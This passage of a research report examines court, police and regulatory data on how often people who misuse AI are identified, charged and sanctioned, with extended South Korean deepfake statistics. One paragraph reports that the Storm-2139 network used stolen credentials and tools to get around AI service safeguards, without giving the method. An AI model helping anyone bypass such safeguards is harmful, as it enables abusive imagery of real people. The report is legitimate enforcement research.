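Most of these opinions have nothing to do with misuse. The largest group, 217 opinions, concerns AI as a tool in litigation, for example when a party filed a document that a chatbot had written. Another 135 concern intellectual property, such as patents or the use of copyrighted books to train models. Only 38 opinions, or 6.8 per cent, fall under harmful conduct. (A table in the paper gives 8.1 per cent because it uses a total of 469.)

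The category containing the 38 opinions covers negligence as well as deliberate harm and crime, so 38 is not a count of misuse either. The category includes a suit against a railway company that allegedly relied on AI to monitor its tracks instead of putting up fences. Some misuse is also filed under other categories. Consumer protection, for example, includes a civil suit over robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and a case about websites that the defendants allegedly fabricated with AI-generated content.

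The study does not count criminal defendants, but its figures on the parties give a rough upper limit on the number of prosecutions, since only the government can bring a federal prosecution. Excluding the 217 opinions on AI as a litigation tool, the government was the plaintiff in 21 of 342 opinions. Nine of those appear to be civil suits by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which leaves 12 possible prosecutions, or 3.5 per cent. The true number may well be lower, because other agencies also bring civil suits. It could also be a little higher if GPT-5 recorded some convicted people as plaintiffs because they were challenging their convictions.

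The number is low partly because most guilty pleas don't lead to a written opinion. Judges write opinions to settle legal disputes, and a guilty plea usually leaves none to settle, so the case ends with a hearing and a short judgment. Most federal convictions come from guilty pleas, so a conviction rate calculated from opinions would mainly describe defendants who contested the charge, the evidence or the verdict.

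GovInfo's court opinions are also all federal, while state courts try most ordinary crime in the US, including much fraud and harassment. Yu and Hutson suggest extending the work to state cases through the commercial databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. They acknowledge that their search terms may have missed relevant opinions. For example, an opinion that used "deepfake" or "ChatGPT" but none of their search terms would not appear in their results.

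The docket, a court's running list of everything filed in a case, is a better source for outcomes because it shows pleas and sentences even when the judge writes no opinion. PACER, the federal docket system, charges fees, and Yu and Hutson considered it and other alternatives to GovInfo less accessible or less informative. Using GovInfo was reasonable for a study of legal arguments, but a study of convictions would need the dockets.

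Yu and Hutson also compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database and found that some kinds of harm, including the category of disinformation, surveillance and influence, had no clear counterpart in court. They argue that whether a harm reaches a federal court depends less on how often it happens than on whether it fits an existing law. This is plausible, but they compared the sizes of categories and did not trace individual incidents to court, so their results can't show what share of incidents led to a case.

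### Charges that do not mention AI

Even a complete collection of dockets would miss some AI misuse, because the charges may not mention AI. To convict someone of wire fraud, a common federal charge for scams, US prosecutors must prove a scheme to defraud, an intent to defraud and the use of electronic communications. These elements are the same whether the caller imitated the victim's grandson or used software to clone the grandson's voice. Alleging that the defendant used a particular AI tool gives the defence something else to dispute, though prosecutors may still mention AI to show how convincing the fraud was.

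Cybercrime researchers have had the same problem for years. Hutchings and Collier point out that official statistics usually count offences by statute, but that British prosecutors have brought many cybercrime cases under fraud or data protection law instead of the Computer Misuse Act. Adding every fraud case would overcount cybercrime, because most have little to do with computers.

If prosecutors charged 50 people who misused AI, but only 20 of the charging documents mentioned it, a keyword search would miss the other 30 cases. The conviction rate among the 20 could still be right for all 50 if courts convict equally often whether or not the documents mention AI. But the rates may differ if prosecutors mention AI mainly when they have strong evidence of it, such as chat logs from the defendant's computer.

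Starting with documented episodes of AI misuse and searching the dockets for each suspect's name is safer than searching by keyword, because it finds ordinary fraud charges that a keyword search misses. However, it works only when the suspect's name is public.

### Cases that prosecutors drop

Court data also omit people whom the police identified but prosecutors did not charge. Prosecutors in many countries rarely publish these decisions, but Chinese prosecutors put some of theirs online. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,630 decisions from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 criminal charges, to test how well language models predict prosecutors' decisions. LJP, or legal judgment prediction, uses only cases that reached a court. The study is not about AI crime, but it shows which cases are missing from court data.

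Chinese prosecutors can decline to prosecute for three reasons:

- The evidence is too weak for a conviction.
- The conduct was not a crime, or the law excludes liability.
- The person committed a crime, but prosecutors use their discretion to waive punishment.

Courts in China acquit fewer than 0.1 per cent of the defendants whom prosecutors bring to trial, according to figures that Lu and colleagues cite. If police sent 1,000 suspects to prosecutors, who dropped 200 cases, and courts convicted 799 of the other 800, the conviction rate would be 99.9 per cent among charged suspects but 79.9 per cent among all suspects. If prosecutors dropped 600 cases instead and courts convicted at the same rate, the rate among all suspects would fall to about 40 per cent.

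Researchers can't use the 4,630 decisions to replace these invented numbers with a real rate, because the decisions include only documents that prosecutors chose to publish. Acquittals are also more common in many other countries, so court records there would show more about weak cases.

The third reason affects how the coding sheet should be filled in. If prosecutors decide that a teenager made sexual deepfakes of a classmate but waive punishment, the coder should enter "yes" for identified, "no" for charged and convicted, and the waiver under other endings. Without the waiver entry, the case would look the same as one that prosecutors dropped because the evidence was weak.

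### A model for listing prosecutions

The Cambridge Computer Crime Database, the source of the 736 British cases discussed earlier, is a good model for a list of AI prosecutions. It covers people whom British authorities have arrested, charged or prosecuted for computer crime since 1 January 2010, according to Alice Hutchings in *Cambridge Computer Crime Database*. It selects cases by the alleged conduct, whichever law prosecutors used, and an AI list could do the same.

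Hutchings updates the database every week, and it records the sentence in many cases. Hutchings and Collier knew the sentence in 505 cases. Courts sent 305 of these offenders (60 per cent) to prison, for an average of 3.6 years.

Some of the Cambridge database's exclusions would not suit a list of AI misuse cases. The database leaves out cases solely about online harassment or child exploitation material, so an AI list with the same rules would miss many cases involving sexual deepfakes and AI-generated abuse images. It also excludes people arrested in Britain for extradition to another country. An AI list should include them and record the foreign court's decision, because much online fraud crosses borders.

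The database also shows how much the people in court can differ from the people who commit the crimes. *Police 100 Times More Likely Than Average Person to Be Convicted* (Williamson, 2025) reports that police officers and staff who had misused police databases made up 42 per cent of British cybercrime convictions in 2024. Police officers and staff are about 0.4 per cent of the population, which is where the 100 in the headline comes from. The comparison is valid for convictions, but it doesn't show that police are 100 times as likely as other people to commit cybercrime. A police force can usually find out which employee searched its records, and it doesn't have to persuade another organisation to investigate.

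Private employers are often less willing to involve the police. Hutchings and Collier cite a Swiss survey in which 29.3 per cent of the commercial sector and 9.5 per cent of the financial sector reported crimes by employees to the police. A list of AI prosecutions would probably have a similar bias, and might include many people who made deepfakes of someone they knew but few anonymous fraudsters abroad.

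Changes in the number of arrests are just as hard to interpret. In early 2016 the database's maintainer wrote in the Light Blue Touchpaper post *Arresting development?* that there had been no new British cybercrime arrests or charges for almost two months. The maintainer attributed this to police preparing a wave of coordinated arrests, not to a fall in crime. Whether or not that guess was right, a few months is too short a period to show a trend.

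### Invented citations in court filings

Courts keep much better records of filings that contain court decisions or quotations invented by AI chatbots, known as hallucinations. Both lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted such filings. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, collects the decisions in which judges respond to them. It had 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

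Charlotin's collection includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An allegation by the other side is not enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions when AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Other collections have different rules. In October, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 British cases, including suspected ones.

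UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compared three counts of US cases in early June. Charlotin listed 1,058 cases, while the legal research services Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 decisions and 797 decisions, respectively. The largest relative gap was in state courts, where Charlotin listed about 340 cases and Westlaw 152. All three counts include only filings in which somebody noticed the error and a court wrote about it.

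#### How often courts impose a penalty

The share of cases that led to a penalty depends on which cases and penalties a researcher counts. The worldwide figure in the table is from Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026). The yearly counts for all US cases are from Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026). The figures for US lawyers are from Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. All three sources use Charlotin's database.

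| Cases | Penalty counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 719 worldwide, to mid-December 2025 | Fine | Not given | About 19% |
| 524 in the US, 2025 | Monetary sanction | 97 | 18.5% |
| 668 in the US, 2026 to 27 July | Monetary sanction | 58 | 8.7% |
| 587 involving US lawyers, to October 2026 | Professional sanction | 116 | 19.8% |
| 587 involving US lawyers, to October 2026 | Any sum above $1, including legal costs | 158 | 26.9% |

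The last two rows overlap for US lawyers, because a court can both fine a lawyer and refer the matter for discipline, so adding them would count some lawyers twice. The median sum was $3,000, although one case involving a lawyer reached $110,204. About 28 per cent of the worldwide cases that Social Science Space examined ended with a warning.

The share of US cases with a monetary sanction fell by more than half between 2025 and 2026, although Langham describes the US figures as an ongoing crackdown. The drop is too large to be chance. An increase in people representing themselves can't explain it, since their share rose only from 59 to 61 per cent. Judges may have become more lenient, or may not have finished with the newer cases. Vaquill AI notes that an entry can record an order to show cause, in which the judge asks the lawyer to explain the error before deciding on a penalty.

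The counts of recent cases may also be incomplete. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin plausibly attributes the decline largely to better AI tools. But subtracting these counts from the database's total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, and the database had only 719 in mid-December 2025. If the quarters are based on decision dates, Charlotin must have added many older cases later, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

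#### Why courts find these cases themselves

A court filing that contains a fake citation also carries the name of the person who filed it. The opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the citation, and the judge or a clerk can check it too. The court can then punish the person under its own rules, without the police or a prosecutor.

AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a typical case. A federal judge in Louisiana reviewing a motion in a personal injury case found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them. The lawyer admitted using Claude. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

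In most AI fraud, a different organisation handles each of these steps, and the case can end at any step. The hallucination cases therefore can't show how often fraudsters are penalised, but they do show that identifying someone doesn't guarantee a penalty.

Court records can't show how often people file fake citations. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, analysed 114 US cases in which opposing lawyers or the court had questioned a lawyer's filing, and found that 90 per cent of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Larger firms may use AI more carefully, or they may have more staff to catch mistakes before filing. If staff are catching the mistakes, lawyers at larger firms could rely on chatbots just as carelessly without appearing in the data.

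#### Whether careless filings count as misuse

Most of these filings result from negligence, not misuse, because the person responsible did not intend to deceive anyone. Nearly all of those people are known, so including all 2,334 cases in a study of AI misuse would make the identification rate much too high.

Knowingly filing text that might be false is different from wanting the court to believe a lie. Lawyers who file unchecked AI text are arguably doing the first, because they now know about hallucinations. The Louisiana judge wrote that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse, which is a good reason to punish the lawyer even without an intent to deceive. It is harder to argue that people without legal training, who made up about 60 per cent of the US cases, knew the risk.

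Some lawyers deceive the court after someone notices the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case, two New York lawyers defended their fake citations and then submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In 2023 the judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. The second submission was misuse if they knew the copies were fake. The judge found conscious avoidance, meaning that they deliberately avoided learning the truth, so a coder should mark the case as doubtful.

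*After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers. Serious consequences were much more common when the lawyer gave misleading explanations, blamed others or repeated the misconduct, and less common after a prompt admission. This does not prove that honesty led to lighter penalties, because lawyers may find less serious errors easier to admit. But it suggests that lawyers are often penalized partly for what they did afterwards, which may not involve AI.

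A practical rule would be to include a filing only if the court found that the person knew the material was false when submitting it. A coder could keep the other cases in a separate file.

### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A company or victim can also sue the perpetrator without waiting for a prosecutor. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in federal court in Virginia against members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), they used exposed customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, and built tools to get around the safeguards. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* adds that users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

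Civil courts can act before anyone knows who the defendants are. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) shows that by 10 January 2025 a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website linked to the scheme. In February, Microsoft named four alleged developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* kept placeholders for unnamed defendants. The company had located two more people, in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names.

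The coder should enter "yes" under both "identified" and "named" for the four developers, and note that Microsoft's complaint contains only allegations. As of February 2025, the two Americans should be coded "yes" under "identified" and "no" under "named". All six should be coded "unknown" under "sanctioned" until there is a judgment or settlement to cite. Losing a website may have disrupted the network, but it does not count as a sanction because it does not penalize a particular person.

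If the foreign defendants ignore the suit, the court can enter a default judgment against them. The judgment would count as a sanction on the coding sheet, but Microsoft might still find it very hard to collect any money in Iran or Vietnam. The coder should therefore record the judgment and any payment separately.

Law360 lists the case as a trademark suit, so a researcher searching by category for AI fraud or hacking cases would not find it. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* calls the same network FizzDogg, so someone collecting cases by name might count it twice.

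### Government suits and professional discipline

Governments also bring civil cases. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the people and companies operating 16 "nudify" websites, which use AI to turn ordinary photos into fake nude images. Closing a site could prevent a great deal of abuse, but the suit did not seek penalties against the users who uploaded the photos. A coder should therefore record any penalty as an outcome for the operators and not mark the users as "sanctioned".

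Other regulatory cases concern misleading claims about AI rather than misuse of it, so this report does not count them. In the opinions that Yu and Hutson studied, the SEC sued over misleading statements about what a company's AI could do. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sued a business called Click Profit over false or unsubstantiated claims that it used AI to find profitable products to sell online. A search of regulators' announcements for "artificial intelligence" could therefore produce a long list of sanctions that includes very few people who used AI to harm anyone.

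A civil plaintiff usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than prosecutors must meet. But many civil cases end before a court considers what happened. Yu and Hutson list some common reasons: the court has no power over a foreign defendant, the plaintiff can't show a concrete injury, or a contract requires private arbitration. A dismissal on such grounds doesn't clear the defendant, so researchers coding these cases should record the reason. They should also record settlements separately, since a defendant may pay without admitting anything.

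Professional bodies can take away a person's right to work in their profession, which a fine does not do. In 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation, after he failed to tell the court about fake citations and falsely blamed an intern. Such penalties can be severe, but they apply only to people with a professional licence. Anonymous fraudsters usually don't have one, and a professional body would have to identify them before it could discipline them.

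## What police and prosecution statistics show

Court records cover only cases with a defendant, so they can't show how many offences never reached court. Police statistics can, because police record a crime when they learn of it, even if they never find a suspect. They still miss crimes that nobody reports. More importantly, police, like courts, usually classify a crime by the law it broke, so most AI misuse can't be identified in their figures.

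South Korea is the most useful exception. Its police count sexual deepfakes separately and publish the number of offences and the number they solved.

### What it means to clear a crime

Police usually open a crime record when a victim, a school or a company reports something and an officer accepts that it may be an offence. They can also open one without a report, for instance after finding illegal images on a seized phone. If they find a suspect, they normally pass the file to prosecutors. The Japanese justice ministry's white paper on crime, *犯罪白書 2025* (法務省, 2025), covers the stages of a case in separate sections on recorded crimes, cleared crimes, suspects, prosecutors' decisions and judgments.

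Police generally call a crime "cleared" or "detected" when they believe they have found the person responsible, although the exact rules differ between countries. The clearance rate, which is the number of cleared crimes divided by the number of recorded crimes, is the closest official measure to the identification rate on the coding sheet. It differs from a conviction rate because prosecutors may find the evidence too weak or waive punishment, and a court may acquit.

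이데일리's news report *지인들 알몸 합성해 뿌린 '그놈'…잡고 보니 동대문서 경찰* (2026) covers a serving police officer in Seoul, South Korea, whom investigators detained on suspicion of making and spreading AI-generated nude images of acquaintances. An earlier case against the officer, for similar conduct, had ended in a suspended prosecution, which is a waiver like the Chinese ones described earlier. A clearance rate would count that earlier case in the same way as one that ended in prison.

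The word "arrest" also causes confusion. According to Financial News's *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), South Korean police arrested 3,557 people for online sex crimes between November 2024 and October 2025, but took only 221 (6.2 per cent) into custody. The Korean term, *geomgeo*, covers suspects whom police have found and booked, including those who go home the same day. The article also gives an "arrest rate" of 77.3 per cent, but this is a clearance rate, the share of reported cases that police solved (3,411 of 4,413).

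### Deepfake sex crimes in South Korea

The table's figures for 2021 to 2024 come from 백 and 박 (2025), *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, a study of deepfake sex crimes for a public foundation in Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul. The figures in the last column come from Financial News and The Korea Herald, which both reported the results of the 2025 crackdown.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024, to 25 October | November 2024 to October 2025 |
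|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports or offences | 156 | 160 | 180 | 964 | 1,827 |
| Suspects | 78 | 85 | 120 | 506 | 1,438 |
| Teenage suspects | 51 | 52 | 91 | 411 | 895 |
| Teenagers' share of suspects | 65.4% | 61.2% | 75.8% | 81.2% | 62.2% |

In the first row, the figures up to October 2024 are reports to the police, while the 1,827 are offences. Of these offences, 1,553 fell under South Korea's law against sexual "false videos". The other 274 involved deepfakes of children or teenagers, and police recorded them under the law on child sexual exploitation.

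Police solved 1,462 of the 1,827 deepfake offences, or 80 per cent. The rate was slightly lower, at 75.4 per cent (1,949 of 2,586), for the other online sex crimes in the same crackdown, such as hidden filming, which need no AI.

Eighty per cent is the best official figure for how often police find someone who has misused AI, but there are three reasons to think it is too high or too uncertain to apply more widely.

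The two counts may not cover the same cases. Police reported how many offences came to their attention in those 12 months and how many they solved, but some of the solved offences may date from before November 2024. This matters because reports had surged just before the crackdown year began. Police had also hardly investigated some offences from October 2025 when they published the results.

Police also find some offences and offenders at the same time. Baek and Park's study describes an operation in southern Gyeonggi in which police caught three teenagers who had sold deepfakes on Telegram and 24 people who had bought them. Probably nobody had reported each buyer. If victims report 100 offences and police solve 50, the clearance rate is 50 per cent. If police then seize a seller's records and trace 100 buyers, they can record and clear 100 more offences. That raises the rate to 75 per cent,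 although the original 100 victims are no more likely to get justice.

The law on "false videos" covers any sexual edit of someone's face, body or voice made against their will, whether or not it involves AI. In one of the court studies that 백 and 박 summarise, offenders had used Photoshop in 8.8 per cent of cases, phone apps in 13.8 per cent and Telegram bots in 1.3 per cent, and had asked someone else to make the image in 22.6 per cent. Police count these offences as deepfakes, so the 1,827 probably include some fakes made by hand.

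### Counting reports, offences and people

Several bodies counted deepfake abuse in 2024, and their totals differ enormously. 백 and 박 give all of the following.

| Unit | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Reports to police, to 25 October | 964 |
| Offences in police crime statistics under the false-video law, whole year | 550 |
| Suspects, to 25 October | 506 |
| Cases of harm from faked images at the national victim support centre, whole year | 1,384 |
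| Requests by the communications regulator to remove or block material, whole year | 23,107 |

Dividing the number of suspects by the number of reports gives 52 per cent, and dividing it by the number of offences gives 92 per cent. Neither figure is an identification rate, because suspects and cases are different units. The second also divides ten months of suspects by twelve months of offences.

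Police recorded only 550 offences in a year with at least 964 reports, and the reason for the gap is unclear. Some reports probably concerned deepfakes of minors, which the crime statistics place under a different law, and others may not have been crimes. These explanations are incomplete, because the crime statistics for 2021 show 259 offences when police had only 156 reports.

A single defendant can also be counted under several offences. In *2024도17801* (2025), a ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원), one person faced charges of making or distributing child sexual exploitation material, making or distributing false videos, possessing exploitation material, and sending obscene messages. A researcher who added up defendants by offence could count this person four times.

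Journalists often mix up these units. The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025) reports that deepfake crime rose from 52 cases in 2022 to 548 in 2024. In 2022 there were 170 recorded offences and 85 suspects, 52 of them teenagers, so both of the article's figures probably count teenage suspects. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) describes the 1,553 false-video offences as crimes that police detected. They make up 35.2 per cent of the 4,413 reported offences, so they must include unsolved ones. Anyone who took them as solved cases would conclude that police had cleared more false-video offences than deepfake offences of all kinds.

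The Korea Herald adds that police counted deepfakes of minors under two headings. That is hard to reconcile with the figures for the four types of offence, which add up to exactly the overall total of 4,413, because double counting would have made their sum higher.

South Korea's education ministry provides a rate for an earlier step, referral to the police. Between January and 6 September 2024, schools reported 434 cases of deepfake abuse to the ministry, and 350 of them (81 per cent) went to the police. The cases involved 617 victims, most of them students. The 81 per cent is a proper transition rate because the 350 cases are a subset of the 434, but it leaves out victims who never told their school.

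### Why the numbers jumped

The rise from 180 reports in 2023 to 964 in ten months of 2024 does not mean that deepfake abuse became five times as common. Kim's *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* dates the start of the public outcry to 19 August 2024, when a series of cases at universities came to light. Police launched a special crackdown on 28 August.

According to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024), police had received 812 reports by late September, 367 of them since the crackdown began. They had therefore received 445 in the first 240 days of the year, or fewer than two a day. In the 59 days from 28 August to 25 October, they received 519, or almost nine a day. Many victims probably learned only then that their photos were circulating, or that the police would take a complaint seriously. The Korea Times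 (2024) reported that the daily average soon fell, from 17.57 in one week of September to 2.86 in late October.

Until the autumn of 2024, prosecutors had to show that the maker of a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. Parliament then removed that requirement and also made it an offence to possess, buy, store or watch such material. Making a sexual deepfake now carries up to seven years in prison, and watching one up to three. Police recorded 550 false-video offences in 2024 and 1,553 in the year from November 2024, but the second figure includes conduct that was legal for most of 2024. Comparing the two would therefore overstate the growth in abuse.

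Since June 2025, police have also been able to work undercover in cases with adult victims. Before then, they could do so only when the victims were children or teenagers. 장 (2026), in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대*, reports that the number of undercover operations rose sharply. More undercover work leads to more recorded offences and more suspects, even if offenders behave as before.

Police solved about 9.35 online sex crimes a day in both of the two latest crackdowns. 이데일리's *‘아동성착취물 2000개’ 가지고 있던 20대男 검거* (2026) reports that they solved 3,267 crimes and caught 3,430 people in the more recent one, compared with 3,411 crimes and 3,557 people the year before. The more recent crackdown ran from 17 November 2025 to 31 October 2026, which is 16 days shorter than the previous one, and this difference can make the lower totals look like a decline.

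In June 2026, police announced that deepfake offences had fallen from the same period a year earlier, and credited stricter laws and intensive enforcement. The fall may be real, and deterrence is a reasonable explanation, particularly for teenagers who had thought of deepfakes as a joke. However, the announcement gave no figure, and the earlier period began only weeks after the scandal, when victims were unusually likely to come forward, so some decline was likely even without deterrence.

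### From suspect to sentence

The crackdown results cover only the police stage, so they do not show how many of the 1,438 deepfake suspects were charged, how many cases prosecutors dropped or how many defendants courts convicted. Baek and Park criticise the police for ending their first deepfake crackdown in March 2025 without even a press release on its overall results.

Of the 506 people whom police had caught by 25 October 2024, 78 could not be convicted because they were between 10 and 14 and exempt from criminal liability. So at most 85 per cent of the suspects could have been convicted. Older teenagers can face charges, but many go through the juvenile justice system instead of an ordinary criminal court.

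Two studies of first-instance judgments cover the other end of the process. 백 and 박 summarise both:

| | Han Min-kyung (2024) | Cho Hye-min (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 124 | 152 |
| Prison | 22% | 42.8% |
| Suspended prison sentence | 48.8% | 47.2% |
| Fine | Not given | 6.9% |
| Acquittal or deferred sentence | Not given | 3.1% |

A deferred sentence follows a finding of guilt, so courts convicted at least 96.9 per cent of the defendants in Cho's study. Like the court records discussed earlier, this high rate mostly shows that prosecutors choose cases they can win. The share of prison sentences is almost twice as high in the later study. Judges may have become stricter, or the two studies may have included different kinds of cases, since neither followed all the defendants from a given year. Many of the fakes in the judgments Han studied were crude edits, and some offenders had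 defaced photos with bodily fluids without using a computer.

Cho could identify 15.9 per cent of the offenders in these judgments as teenagers, compared with 62 per cent of the deepfake suspects police caught in the 2025 crackdown. The true share in the judgments may be higher, because they do not state ages and Cho relied on passages in which a judge treated the offender's youth as a reason for leniency. Even so, the gap suggests that many teenage suspects never reach an ordinary criminal court.

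The share of offences that end in a conviction therefore depends heavily on the missing charge rate. Suppose that police clear 80 per cent of offences and courts convict 97 per cent of the people charged. If prosecutors charge 30 per cent of the cleared cases, 23 per cent of offences end in a conviction, and if they charge 80 per cent, 62 per cent do. Both charge rates are invented, and the police figures don't show which is closer to the true rate.

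Older conviction rates would not answer the question either, because the law has since changed. Han found that verdicts often depended on whether the defendant had intended to distribute the fake, a requirement that judges interpreted strictly. Prosecutors no longer have to prove this intent for newer offences, so they can probably charge more suspects than before.

### Counts from Japan and Northern Ireland

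Japan's police also record whether a case involves AI, but only when the victims are children. Jiji Press's *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reports that police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026, up from 60 in the first half of 2025. There were 114 cases in all of 2025.

The figures count cases that police handled, not cases they solved, so they can't provide a clearance rate. They may also count victims rather than incidents. The 123 cases involved 123 victims: 79 junior high school students, 38 high school students, three elementary school pupils and three others. If one student made fakes of five classmates, the police may have counted five cases. Japan's National Police Agency warned in February 2026 that there may be more such cases than it knows about (警察庁, *令和７年における少年非行及び子供の性被害の状況について*, 2026).

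For cybercrime in general, Japanese police publish the number of both solved cases and suspects, and the two can differ widely. 埼玉県警察's *令和７年中のサイバー犯罪の検挙と対策* (2026), a summary by the police in Saitama, north of Tokyo, lists 1,126 solved cases and 539 suspects in 2025, or about two cases per suspect. For South Korean deepfake cases, the ratio was almost exactly one to one.

Someone asked the Police Service of Northern Ireland, under freedom of information law, for the number of deepfake offences by minors in 2024 and 2025. In their response, *Offences by Minors Involving Deepfake Content (2024–2025)*, the police confirmed that they held the information but refused to supply it because finding it would cost more than the legal limit. This suggests that the police database has no searchable deepfake tag and that staff would have to read individual case files. Without a count, it is impossible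 to calculate a rate, and the refusal does not mean that such offences are rare or go unpunished.

An officer could easily add a tag when first recording a crime, but the information would be very hard to reconstruct later. The simplest tag would record whether AI was used as "yes", "no" or "unknown". Officers would still miss some AI use, since a victim of a voice-clone scam may never learn that the voice was fake.

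### Enforcement of the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, a US federal law in force since May 2025, makes some AI misuse easier to find in court records. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, and it has a separate term, "digital forgeries", for deepfakes. A researcher can therefore search for the charge rather than relying on court documents to mention AI.

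The first known conviction came almost 11 months later. The Washington Times (2026) reported that James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, had pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. The local US attorney said prosecutors "believe" Strahler was the first person convicted under the Act, so the Justice Department may not have a complete list. According to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Strahler had used more than 100 AI models on a phone and made over 700 images for a website dedicated to child sexual abuse material.

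Strahler's case moved fairly quickly. A&E dates the federal charges to 23 June 2025, five weeks after the Act became law, and Strahler pleaded guilty nine and a half months later.

404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. Most of that term must be for the other two offences, since 백 and 박 put the maximum under the Act at two years. The sentence is therefore a poor guide to what someone could expect if their only offence was publishing deepfakes of adults.

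One conviction doesn't show whether enforcement is weak or strong. The Act does not apply to images published before May 2025, and federal cases can take more than a year. State prosecutors can also use state deepfake laws, and those cases would not appear in a federal count. Most importantly, calculating a conviction rate would require the number of offences reported under the Act, including those that led to no charges.

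Counting convictions under the Take It Down Act will also leave out some of its effects. The US Department of Justice has seized websites that published fake nude images of famous women, and shared its evidence with the French authorities, who arrested a person in Nice on French charges. If a French court convicts that person, the conviction will appear in French statistics, while the American Take It Down Act cases will show the website seizures but no defendant.

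### A comparison with other cybercrime

South Korea's 80 per cent looks very high next to the best-known estimate for cybercrime. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that only about 3 in 1,000 reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. It compared arrests with the number of incidents reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It then lowered the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.05 per cent to allow for unreported incidents, assuming that there were about six incidents for every one in the FBI's database.

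Third Way's estimate predates generative AI and uses data from a decade ago. It also counts arrests rather than solved incidents, so it isn't a clearance rate. An arrest that solves hundreds of complaints, for example against a gang that defrauded hundreds of people, counts only once. The share of incidents that police solved was probably higher than the estimate, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to match the South Korean rate.

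More recent official figures cannot simply replace the older ones. The Home Office cannot link the outcomes of fraud cases in England and Wales to individual offences. In their summary, the Saitama police give the total number of cybercrimes they solved, but the number of recorded offences only for certain types, such as 816 thefts through online banking. Dividing the 1,126 solved cases by those 816 thefts would give a meaningless clearance rate of 138 per cent, because the solved cases include other types of cybercrime.

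The gap between South Korean deepfake cases and cybercrime in general exists mainly because deepfake offenders often know their victims. A student who makes a fake nude of a classmate usually needs a photo that only certain people have, and shares the fake with people who know them both, so the victim can often give the police a short list of suspects. In Cho's study of judgments, 40.3 per cent of victims were acquaintances of the offender and 6.9 per cent were current or former partners. In Japan, about half of the offenders in cases from January to September 2025 were classmates of the victim, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Images of Minors Spark Police Action in Japan* (2025).

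Fraudsters and hackers rarely know their victims and often live abroad. Japan's National Police Agency wrote in *令和７年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について* (2026) that cyberattackers have the advantage because they face a relatively low risk of exposure. Even for sex crimes, South Korean police depend on foreign companies for evidence. They sent 26,697 requests for data to foreign messaging services and platforms and received replies to 58 per cent, according to The Korea Times. A police officer at the forum where these figures were presented called for South Korea to join the Budapest Convention, the treaty that American and French investigators used in the Nice case.

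Neither the 80 per cent nor the 0.3 per cent therefore shows how often police find people who misuse AI in general. A fairer comparison would be between crimes of the same type committed with and without AI. The closest example in these figures is the South Korean crackdown, where police solved 80 per cent of deepfake offences and 75 per cent of other online sex crimes. These rates give no sign that using AI made the offenders harder to catch, though the difference could reflect the priority police gave to deepfakes or the large number of teenage offenders who did little to hide.

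## Individual cases followed from first report to outcome

Police totals show how many deepfake offences investigators solved in a year, but not what happened after a particular offence. Following individual cases can show that, and is also a good test of the coding sheet because real cases often don't fit its fields neatly.

The eight cases below come from the United States, Spain, Japan and Hong Kong. They were chosen for variety, so they can't be used to estimate a conviction rate. Courts convicted someone in three of them, but two of those three, the Sanchez fraud and the Japanese malware case, were included because they ended in a conviction.

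| Case and start | Harm | What led to the suspect | Charge and verdict | Other penalty | Time from start to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
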